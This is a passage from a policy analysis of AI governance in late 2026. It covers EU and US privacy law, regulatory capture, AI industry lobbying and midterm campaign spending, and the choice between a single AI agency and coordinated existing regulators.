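Cheap re-identification makes that dispute more important. Under the GDPR, whether data counts as personal already depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost and time involved. When an investigator had to spend hours on each anonymous account, a company could plausibly say that nobody was likely to do so. If an AI agent can do the job for a few dollars, much more text should count as personal data. The Commission's wording would have let a company consider only whether it was reasonably likely to identify the person itself, but that defence would also weaken as capable agents became available to everyone.

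The member states were more willing to help AI developers. Their position would allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards, and clarify when developers have a lawful ground for using personal data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes this as opening personal data to AI training, while the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as simplification. Clearer rules would help developers, who now face different interpretations in different countries, but clear rules can still give personal data weak protection.

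The Commission's proposed *Digitaler Omnibus* would also weaken employees' data rights, according to European Trade Union Institute research described by Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org. Uber drivers have used the GDPR to obtain the data the company holds on them and defend their rights at work. The proposal would let companies refuse some requests made for purposes other than data protection, which might include a driver's request for evidence in a pay dispute.

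The European Parliament has not settled its own position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings many GDPR complaints. The current GDPR remains in force until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### American privacy law in late 2026

The United States still has no general federal privacy law. By June 2026, 22 states had passed their own, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Most of these laws let people see their data, delete it and opt out of its sale, and require companies to get consent before using sensitive data.

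Some states are beginning to address threats specific to AI. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) lists recent amendments in five states that cover matters such as facial recognition, precise location and sensitive inferences. Washington's 2023 health data law protects information that a company infers about a person's health, and lets individuals sue. California now lets residents use one website to ask every registered data broker to delete their data. The woman with epilepsy would therefore be much better protected in Seattle or Los Angeles than in a state with no such law.

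In April 2026, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, a national bill that would give all Americans rights similar to those in most state laws, but override state laws on the same subjects. Its supporters want to spare companies from following dozens of different rules. *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act’s Merits and Political Appeal* (2026), from the technology policy institute ITIF, adds that the bill borrows heavily from state laws that both parties have supported.

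The SECURE Data Act's limit on data collection is weak because companies could collect whatever was reasonably necessary for the purposes they had disclosed, and so could collect more by disclosing more purposes. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told Congress that few consumers read such disclosures and none can change them. EPIC argues in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that a weak federal law that overrides state laws would be worse than no federal law. Whether that is true for a particular person depends on where they live. A Californian would probably lose protection, while someone in a state with no privacy law would gain some.

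According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *The SECURE Data Act*, the bill would exempt small companies. It would cover companies that handle data on more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, and those that handle data on at least 100,000 people and earn a quarter of their revenue from selling it. But the number of people in a company's records is a poor measure of the harm it can do with AI. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, a start-up could try to identify 50,000 anonymous accounts for $50,000 to $200,000 and remain below both thresholds.

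The bill is very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Earlier attempts in 2022 and 2024 failed partly because of disagreement about overriding state laws. Bracy reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and that Representative Frank Pallone, who criticised the bill for overriding so many state protections, is in line to lead the House committee responsible for it. A stronger bill is now more likely to get a hearing, but it would still need enough Republican support to pass the Senate, as well as President Trump's signature.

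### Consent, slow enforcement and small firms

Privacy laws often rely on people to protect themselves by giving or refusing consent. At the hearing on the SECURE Data Act, the Republican congressman Cliff Bentz admitted that he scrolls quickly through online policies and clicks "yes". Inference makes this problem worse, because people cannot make an informed choice about a fact that a company has not yet worked out. For example, the Reddit user who complained about a hook turn did not think he was disclosing his home city.

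People can also reveal things about others. If a man's sister and mother tell a chatbot that they carry a gene for a disease, the company can estimate his risk even though he has never used the service. Limits on what data companies collect and what they use it for handle such cases better than consent does, because they apply whether or not anyone clicks "yes". The GDPR has both kinds of protection, but most Europeans notice it mainly through consent banners, which also follow from a separate law on cookies.

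Enforcement has been slow. PPC Land cites official figures showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. Few fines don't necessarily mean that a law is failing, since an authority may settle a complaint by getting a company to delete someone's data. But Portugal's authority itself blames a shortage of specialist staff and procedures that require physical copies of documents.

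Ireland's authority has a different problem, because many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. In January 2025 an EU court required it to investigate a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data, filed nearly seven years earlier on the GDPR's first day. Noyb claims Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies. Companies don't have to pay while they appeal, so this figure reflects slow courts as well as a slow regulator. AI models can go through several generations during such delays.

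Compliance is also expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visitor numbers. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites cut their use of these companies for European visitors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained market share relative to smaller rivals.

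Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study is therefore good evidence that the GDPR helped dominant firms at first, but weaker evidence that the help was permanent. It counts the websites using each supplier and does not measure profits or the quality of privacy protection. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found a larger loss in mobile apps: about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on data that their users would not have wanted to give.

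Similar effects in AI would strengthen companies that already hold a lot of data. Meta can train on its own users' posts under a legitimate interest, while a start-up has no such archive and may not be able to afford the lawyers it would need to use someone else's. Legislators could exempt small firms from paperwork but still forbid them to re-identify people or sell health data, which would help honest start-ups without repeating the gap in the SECURE Data Act.

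### One subject, every sector

Data protection authorities complicate the choice between specialised regulators and broad institutions because they specialise in one subject but work across sectors. They can't raise unemployment benefits, test a model for dangerous biological knowledge or break up a monopoly, but they can investigate both hospitals and supermarkets because the law they enforce applies to both. They protected people against some uses of AI years before the EU had an AI law, and nobody had to prove that AI was involved.

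In the United States, the FTC has authority over most industries, with exceptions such as banks and many non-profit organisations. It can punish a chatbot company, an app maker or a data broker for deceiving people, but no general federal law lets it require them to collect less data or to respect the purpose for which people shared it. Congress could pass such a law for the FTC to enforce, without creating a new agency. California instead set up a specialised privacy agency after a 2020 referendum. The agency enforces a law that covers most large businesses and protects their employees and job applicants as well as their customers.

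A broad law still needs a regulator with enough staff, and Portugal's authority does not have enough. The law must also make clear who decides a case. Uncertainty on this point led to Italy's authority losing a €15 million fine it had imposed. Giving an agency wider duties would not reduce either problem. When a police force or an intelligence service buys personal data, a privacy regulator may have no power over the buyer, so legislators have to limit the government directly and rely on courts to enforce the limits.

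## How does corporate political power affect what any regulator can do?

Politicians give regulators their legal powers and, in most cases, their funding. Companies that can influence politicians can therefore weaken a privacy authority, a safety institute or a tax office without dealing with it directly. AI companies can seek influence through lobbying, their control of technical information, jobs for former officials, the government's reliance on their products, and campaign money.

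### Regulatory capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of how an industry captures its regulator. A regulator can help established companies by keeping out competitors or holding up prices. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new long-distance airline since its creation in 1938. Suppose a rule costs 50 million customers $2 each and gives five companies $20 million each. Each company has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, but a customer has little reason to spend even an afternoon fighting it.

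Later scholars found this too simple. Many industries want weaker rules, not strict ones that keep out competitors, and companies sometimes lose, as most large airlines did when they opposed the deregulation of air fares in 1978. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter also asked for better proof of capture, arguing that a rule may match a company's wishes without the company having captured the regulator.

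*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. It defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad policies that companies did not influence and good policies that they successfully lobbied for.

The researchers held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One said AI developers weren't trying to do this because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that no longer applies.

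Anyone who alleges regulatory capture also has to say what the public interest is. The interviewees named 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but privacy and economic security each came up in only one. Even experts who distrust the industry may therefore pay little attention to incomes and personal data.

### Lobbying

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered were with industry.

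OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

New York's law on frontier models suggests what lobbying can achieve. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it, and in December she signed it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The lobbying probably contributed, but Hochul also had a legitimate reason for the change, which was to spare companies from following two different sets of rules.

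### Control of technical information

Most people who understand frontier models in detail work for the companies that build them. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. About 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. In 2021 Google spent as much on DeepMind alone as the American government did on all academic AI research outside defence.

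This expertise helps companies decide what officials talk about. Interviewees mentioned this agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. A company might offer officials a convenient way to measure one harm and so draw their attention away from others. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

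Agenda-setting could help explain why oversight bodies check for so few dangers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because hacking would be easier to test for than job losses even without corporate lobbying.

Companies might also overwhelm officials with technical claims. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and a small agency may struggle to check thousands of claims. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this idea on 2,664 substantial comments about 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

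The result makes it unlikely that companies win mainly by flooding the public record. It provides little evidence about private meetings, and it doesn't show whose comments officials followed. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to public comments, they made no change to the binding text.

### Officials who change jobs, and governments that need suppliers

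Officials who hope to work for an AI company may hesitate to offend it, and former officials can lobby their old colleagues. After serving as a French minister for digital affairs, Cédric O helped found the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, including people moving between government and industry. They found ten prominent cases of such moves, six of them American. In four of the ten, officials still owned part of a company while in office.

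The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of how common they are. Job moves appeared in 24% of the articles collected by experts on capture, but in only 5% of a more systematic sample from Reuters. The two people who classified each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

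A complete ban on such moves would also deprive governments of expertise. Danielle Allen and her colleagues want technical graduates to spend part of their careers in public service, but few would do so if it barred them from industry for life. Governments would lose less expertise if they only made former officials wait before lobbying their old office, though the officials could still advise lobbyists during that time.

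Governments also depend on AI companies as suppliers. The British and American testing institutes need a developer's consent to examine a model, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company they are checking. A tax office that has built its work around one company's model can't quickly switch to another, which gives the company leverage when the contract comes up for renewal.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

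Experts identified donations and gifts as an important channel of influence in only four of the 17 interviews in early 2024, although one expert expected them to become important. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused groups had spent $72.3 million for or against congressional candidates by November 2026. Industry groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million.

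Most of the money went through super PACs, campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table is based on Gage's account of the main networks.

| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light rules and one national law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
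| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier models | Four of its Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Less political power for the AI industry | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The biggest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's frontier model law, sought the Democratic nomination. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two largest networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, or 42% of their primary spending. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him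 and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest of these, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

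### What the money bought

The results give little evidence that AI money decided elections. Public First supported candidates of both parties with much the same message, and they won or lost largely along party lines. Bores lost even though more AI money was spent for him than against him. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

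The perfect record of the groups that opposed industry allies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but voters can say this and still vote for their usual party.

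Success rates can also overstate a group's influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the technology critic Molly White (2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Its preferred candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races (56%), but they also won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, which raised its overall success rate to 91%.

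A group can gain influence without changing an election result, because other politicians may fear becoming its next target. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress came from that fear, and that the losses have reduced it. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of AI industry groups as well.

Political donations can also buy lawmakers' attention. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group told some offices that the visitors were donors and others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when the office had been told the visitors were donors.

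Evidence that donations change votes is weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that in three-quarters of cases, donations had no significant effect on how members voted or had the opposite of the expected effect. But studies of votes don't measure influence earlier in the process, such as when a donor persuades a committee chair to drop a clause from a bill.

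### The fight over state laws

The AI industry's main political aim is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. A weak national law that overrode state laws would strip regulators of power in every state at once, without companies having to capture any of them.

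In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois both adopted their frontier model laws after he signed the order.

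Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) presents the order as a victory for the industry over the public. It cites a survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role. The order comes closer to capture than any other episode since 2024, because the president gave companies much of what they wanted after Congress had refused. Still, he had opposed AI regulation since returning to office and wanted to stay ahead of China, so he might have signed the order without any lobbying.

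The midterms have made broad preemption much less likely. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires testing of the most powerful models and includes narrower preemption. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, as seemed possible the morning after the election, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

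### OpenAI's policy paper and its critics

AI companies also try to influence policy by publishing ideas. In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund and other social measures. Critics thought it might distract people from the industry's opposition to regulation. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that such large changes would never happen by themselves, so the paper amounted to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He wanted the industry to put its political money and lobbying skill behind the proposals.

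OpenAI described the paper as a starting point for others to refine or challenge through the democratic process. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, said OpenAI had the largest stake in the debate but was right that governments were treating an economy-wide change as a technology problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed the paper's suggestions on audits and incident reports. He also pointed out that Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, was attacking Bores for supporting similar policies.

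A company's political spending is easier to check than its motives. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, so his donations are imperfect evidence of company policy. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leicht's test is awkward for Anthropic as well. The company has published plans to help displaced workers, but the network it funds campaigns mainly for safety rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in that network on condition that the money not go to elections, although a gift for policy work can free other money for campaigning. Neither large network's main demands include payments to people who lose their jobs, so a voter who saw only their advertisements could conclude that AI policy was only about safety rules.

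### Wealth and democratic institutions

AI-focused groups have so far spent little on politics compared with what AI's owners may be able to spend in future. Carvalho (2025) argues that AI could concentrate wealth so much that it weakens democratic institutions. For example, rich owners could pay for political campaigns, friendly politicians could cut their taxes or protect their markets, and the owners would then have more to spend on the next campaign. Just 0.1% of a $100 billion fortune is $100 million, which is more than all the AI-focused groups spent on candidates in the midterms. Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election.

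Competition could interrupt this process by spreading AI's profits among many companies and their customers. Voters could too, and in November 2026 they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But a nearby data centre is easier to notice than the reporting thresholds in a frontier model law, and corporate money probably has its greatest effect on technical rules that voters don't pay attention to. The problem would get worse if people also lost political power because employers no longer needed their work, as Trammell and Ho fear.

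### Disclosure and limits on campaign money

The simplest remedy would be for Congress to require any group that pays for campaigning to name its large donors. Super PACs must already name theirs, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* notes that Public First is such a nonprofit, and that Anthropic chose to announce its gift.

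Lobbying disclosure in the United States has a similar gap, because lobbyists report their clients, fees and subjects but not which officials they met. Senior members of the European Commission publish their meetings with lobbyists, which allowed researchers to calculate industry's share of the meetings about AI. However, disclosure does not prevent such meetings, and its effect depends on voters caring enough to look at the records.

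Limits on spending would go further, but the US Constitution allows few of them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on gifts to candidates but struck down limits on campaign spending, which it treated as a form of speech. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave corporations the right to spend unlimited sums on independent campaigning, though it upheld disclosure rules. An appeals court then removed the limits on gifts to groups that only campaign independently, which made super PACs possible. Congress can't reverse these rulings by ordinary law. Britain, by contrast, limits what political parties and outside campaigners may spend before a general election.

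American governments can still limit the influence of political donations in some ways. New York City gives candidates who accept its conditions $8 of public money for each dollar of small local donations, which makes them less dependent on rich donors. Federal law also bars government contractors from giving to candidates, parties and super PACs. The ban can cover an AI company with a Pentagon contract, but the company's executives may still give unlimited amounts of their own money to a super PAC.

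### Competition law and independent funding

Competition law could reduce companies' political power at its source. In *Voters Handed Congress a Mandate to Confront Corporate Power and Technofascism*, Radsch (2026) wants Congress to treat breaking up monopolies and governing AI as one agenda. Stigler's theory gives this some support, because ten medium-sized companies find it harder to organise than two large ones, and each gains less from a favourable rule.

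Rivalry between AI companies has already divided the industry's political spending. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White says the political conflict mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. If one company had owned both, the campaign for safety rules might have had far less money. But competitors can still lobby together against a tax that would hurt them all.

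Break-ups are also slow and hard to win. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024, but in 2025 the judge refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The same year, as Third Way notes, a court rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly in social media.

Another approach is to protect the regulator's budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not vote on it each year. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but a year later Congress cut the maximum the bureau could receive by almost half, and the administration tried to dismiss most of its staff. Independent funding makes it harder for hostile politicians to underfund an agency without attracting notice, but it does not stop them from cutting its budget openly.

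Industry fees are an alternative source of funding. They pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget and help it review drugs faster, but critics worry that the fees make the agency treat drug companies as customers. A general levy on AI companies, set by law and not tied to any particular approval, would reduce that risk.

Officials also need enough knowledge to question a company's technical claims, which none of these measures provides. To build it, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and civil society, and research funding that does not come from industry. Both steps would help a privacy authority as much as a safety institute.

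### A harder target or a bigger prize

Companies might find it harder to capture an agency that oversaw AI in every industry, but they might also try harder. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that agencies that regulate a single industry are especially prone to capture. Hospitals, banks and shops often want different things from a broader regulator, so none of them can easily dominate it. This protection may be weaker for AI, because the buyers of a technology can share its makers' interests. HarbourLine, the imaginary call-centre company, would probably join its AI supplier in opposing limits on voice analysis.

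*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that interest groups would have more to gain from controlling a central regulator. AI companies would seek that control, and doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, all of whom AI might replace, could also press the agency to protect them from competition. Some of that pressure would serve the public, for instance by keeping a dangerous medical chatbot off the market, but some would only keep prices high.

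In a 1999 paper, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort found a reason to divide powers between regulators. In their model, a company has private information about its costs, and regulators who discover it may hide it from the government in return for favours. Separate regulators each learn only part of this information and don't know what the others have found, so each has less to offer the company and secret deals are harder to arrange.

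Suppose a company gains $10 million if one damaging fact stays hidden and $30 million if two do. It could offer a single regulator who knew both facts up to $30 million in favours. If two regulators knew one fact each, and the company expected the second to disclose theirs, it would offer the first no more than $10 million. The government could then keep the first regulator honest with lower pay or weaker penalties.

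The benefit of separating regulators disappears if they are all honest, since separation then only stops them from sharing what they know. It also depends on how the government combines their decisions. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of capturing each of two regulators, and its success with one doesn't affect its chances with the other. If it needs approval from both, its chance of capturing both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If it needs approval from only one, its chance of capturing at least one is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%, compared with 30% for a single regulator. Dividing powers therefore protects the public when each regulator can stop a harmful practice, but not when companies can choose the most lenient regulator.

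### Government power over companies

Presidents and ministers may want control of a powerful regulator as much as companies do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government can use its power against a company that disagrees with it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems.

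Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

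The Pentagon's concern about depending on a supplier was reasonable, because an army has to know that its software will work in a war, and a developer may be able to change a model after selling it. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from another company. The label also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors, which could discourage companies from objecting to how a government uses AI.

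A broad AI agency that could withhold licences would give a government more ways to apply such pressure. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make it harder to apply that pressure or to give a favoured company a secret exemption. But appeals take time and money, and a smaller company in Anthropic's position might have dropped its restrictions on surveillance rather than pay to fight in two courts.

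## Should there be one AI agency, many coordinated regulators or new democratic bodies?

Someone has to oversee AI in hospitals, banks and call centres. Governments can create a single AI agency, rely on the regulators they have, give those regulators a shared central office, or set up registers and licences for them to use. A single agency could give a government too much power over companies. The designs also differ in expertise, the gaps they cover, speed, how much coordination they need, how easily the public can tell who is responsible, and how likely a legislature is to approve them. Tinbergen's rule holds that a government needs at least as many policy tools as it has goals, so any of these designs would still need separate policies on incomes.

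### A single agency

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argued for a new agency in Brookings' 2023 *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had said that there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books". Wheeler agreed, but said that legislators wrote those laws for an industrial economy and that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. He expected existing regulators to handle AI's effects in their own sectors, but thought their separate decisions would not amount to a national policy.

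Wheeler's agency would start by identifying a risk and estimating its size. Its staff would then work with industry experts on a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough, and penalise companies that broke it. An AI system that affects national security would face stricter rules than one in an online game.

A law's age is weak evidence that it leaves a gap in regulation. The 1914 act is general enough that the FTC could use it in 2023 against GoodRx for sharing health data. Congress could fill the gap in the FTC's powers over data collection without creating a new agency. Wheeler's codes would also depend on industry experts, who already have a lot of influence over which dangers officials consider.

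The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) makes a different argument for a central regulator. An aviation regulator can check AI in aircraft and a medical regulator can check it in hospitals, but a general-purpose AI model may have dangerous abilities that fall outside every regulator's field. The group wanted a central regulator to examine such models before release and apply stricter rules to more capable ones. This is a good reason to have a body that tests models, but that body would leave most of AI's effects on workers and customers to other institutions.

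Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar, also favours a digital agency. It would promote competition, protect privacy and limit abuse in social media, search, online marketplaces, mobile apps and advertising technology. But MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, argues that it should regulate AI only within those industries, as any other sector regulator would. It could, for example, stop sellers in an online marketplace from using software to fix prices, but it would not supervise the makers of general-purpose AI models. Congress would need a different agency for that. MacCarthy reports that Anton Korinek and others have proposed one, staffed by machine learning experts who would advise the specialised regulators.

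MacCarthy's distinction matters because examining a model and judging its uses take different skills. It also leaves gaps, since MacCarthy's agency would have no authority over voice analysis at the imaginary call-centre company HarbourLine, which is not a social network or a search engine.

An agency with power over every use of AI would close that gap, but it would have to make decisions about almost everything. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, from the free-market R Street Institute, accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge. But it argues that deciding how far to trust AI in policing takes quite different knowledge from deciding that in music, and that dozens of agencies already have this specialised knowledge. It warns that one agency for all uses would become a "shadow legislator" with power over the whole economy. This is a strong objection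 to an agency that regulates every use of AI, but a weak one to an agency that only examines models.

### Existing regulators alone

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued the opposite in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work* (The Hill, 2023). She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency". She argued that a new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways, take years to set up and then compete with other agencies for money.

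Montgomery's plan would still have required a lot from Congress, including more money for AI expertise in each agency, a central advisory office with no power to regulate, and a national privacy law, which the United States still does not have. IBM also had an interest in the question, because rules about particular uses would place many of the duties on the businesses that buy its software.

R Street also argues from history, noting that the United States has never had a regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics and has relied instead on the courts, consumer protection law, competition, and rules for particular products such as medical devices. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) offers electricity as a counterexample, because governments regulate its supply directly as well as the appliances that use it. But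 the state electricity commissions had limited tasks, so the precedent supports a regulator for AI models better than one for everything people do with them.

The Cato Institute warns that a single body would be inadequate for AI's many uses and could gain unwarranted power over whole industries. It prefers "soft law", such as voluntary standards and guidance. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry about power reasonable, but soft law does not always protect against it, as the nominally voluntary American system of June 2026 showed.

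Relying on existing regulators also leaves some harms in the gaps between their areas of authority. American health privacy law usually doesn't cover consumer chatbot companies, as the woman with epilepsy discovered, and training health officials in AI would not change that.

### Regulators with a shared centre

In March 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended leaving AI regulation to sector regulators but adding what it called "horizontal capacity". According to Hogan Lovells' *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*, this meant the federal government would develop common basic requirements, help sector regulators work together and deal with risks that cross sectors. In a fact sheet, NTIA also suggested national registers of high-risk AI systems, harmful incidents and audits.

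A register of incidents could reveal problems that separate regulators would miss. If a bank and a hospital used the same faulty hiring software, each might receive one complaint and treat it as an isolated mistake. An official who saw both complaints could look for a common cause.

A central office can also make coordination simpler. If 12 regulators all deal with one another directly, they have 66 relationships to maintain (12 × 11 / 2), compared with only 12 if each deals with a central office instead. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some regulators, such as those for railways and banking, rarely need to consult each other.

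The NTIA could only give advice. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) noted that the NTIA's report might influence how agencies carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked that order ten months later. The federal government has not built the proposed national registers. It has a central technical office, the testing centre at NIST, but that office does not coordinate the regulators of hiring or lending.

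Britain tried a similar design. In March 2023 the government published five principles for existing regulators to apply to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It created no AI regulator and gave the existing ones no new powers. Regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance already had a joint forum for digital questions. In February 2024 the government added £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills.

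British ministers expected to make the principles a legal duty later, and their successors promised binding rules for the most powerful models. But Britain still had no general AI law in late 2026. Its regulators have kept the flexibility ministers wanted, though this has caused some confusion for the public. No British regulator specialises in recruitment, for example, so an applicant who suspects that software rejected her unfairly may have to try the data protection authority, the equality commission or an employment tribunal.

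### Registers and licensed private regulators

Hadfield thinks governments argue too much about which rules to adopt and too little about the legal machinery for making and enforcing them. The simplest of the three additions she proposes is a national register of frontier models. A developer would have to tell the government how much computing power and data it used, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The information would be confidential, and the model would not have to meet any standard.

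When Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed this in 2023, they suggested starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. Above that size, officials no longer knew which models existed, though models might not become dangerous until they were much larger.

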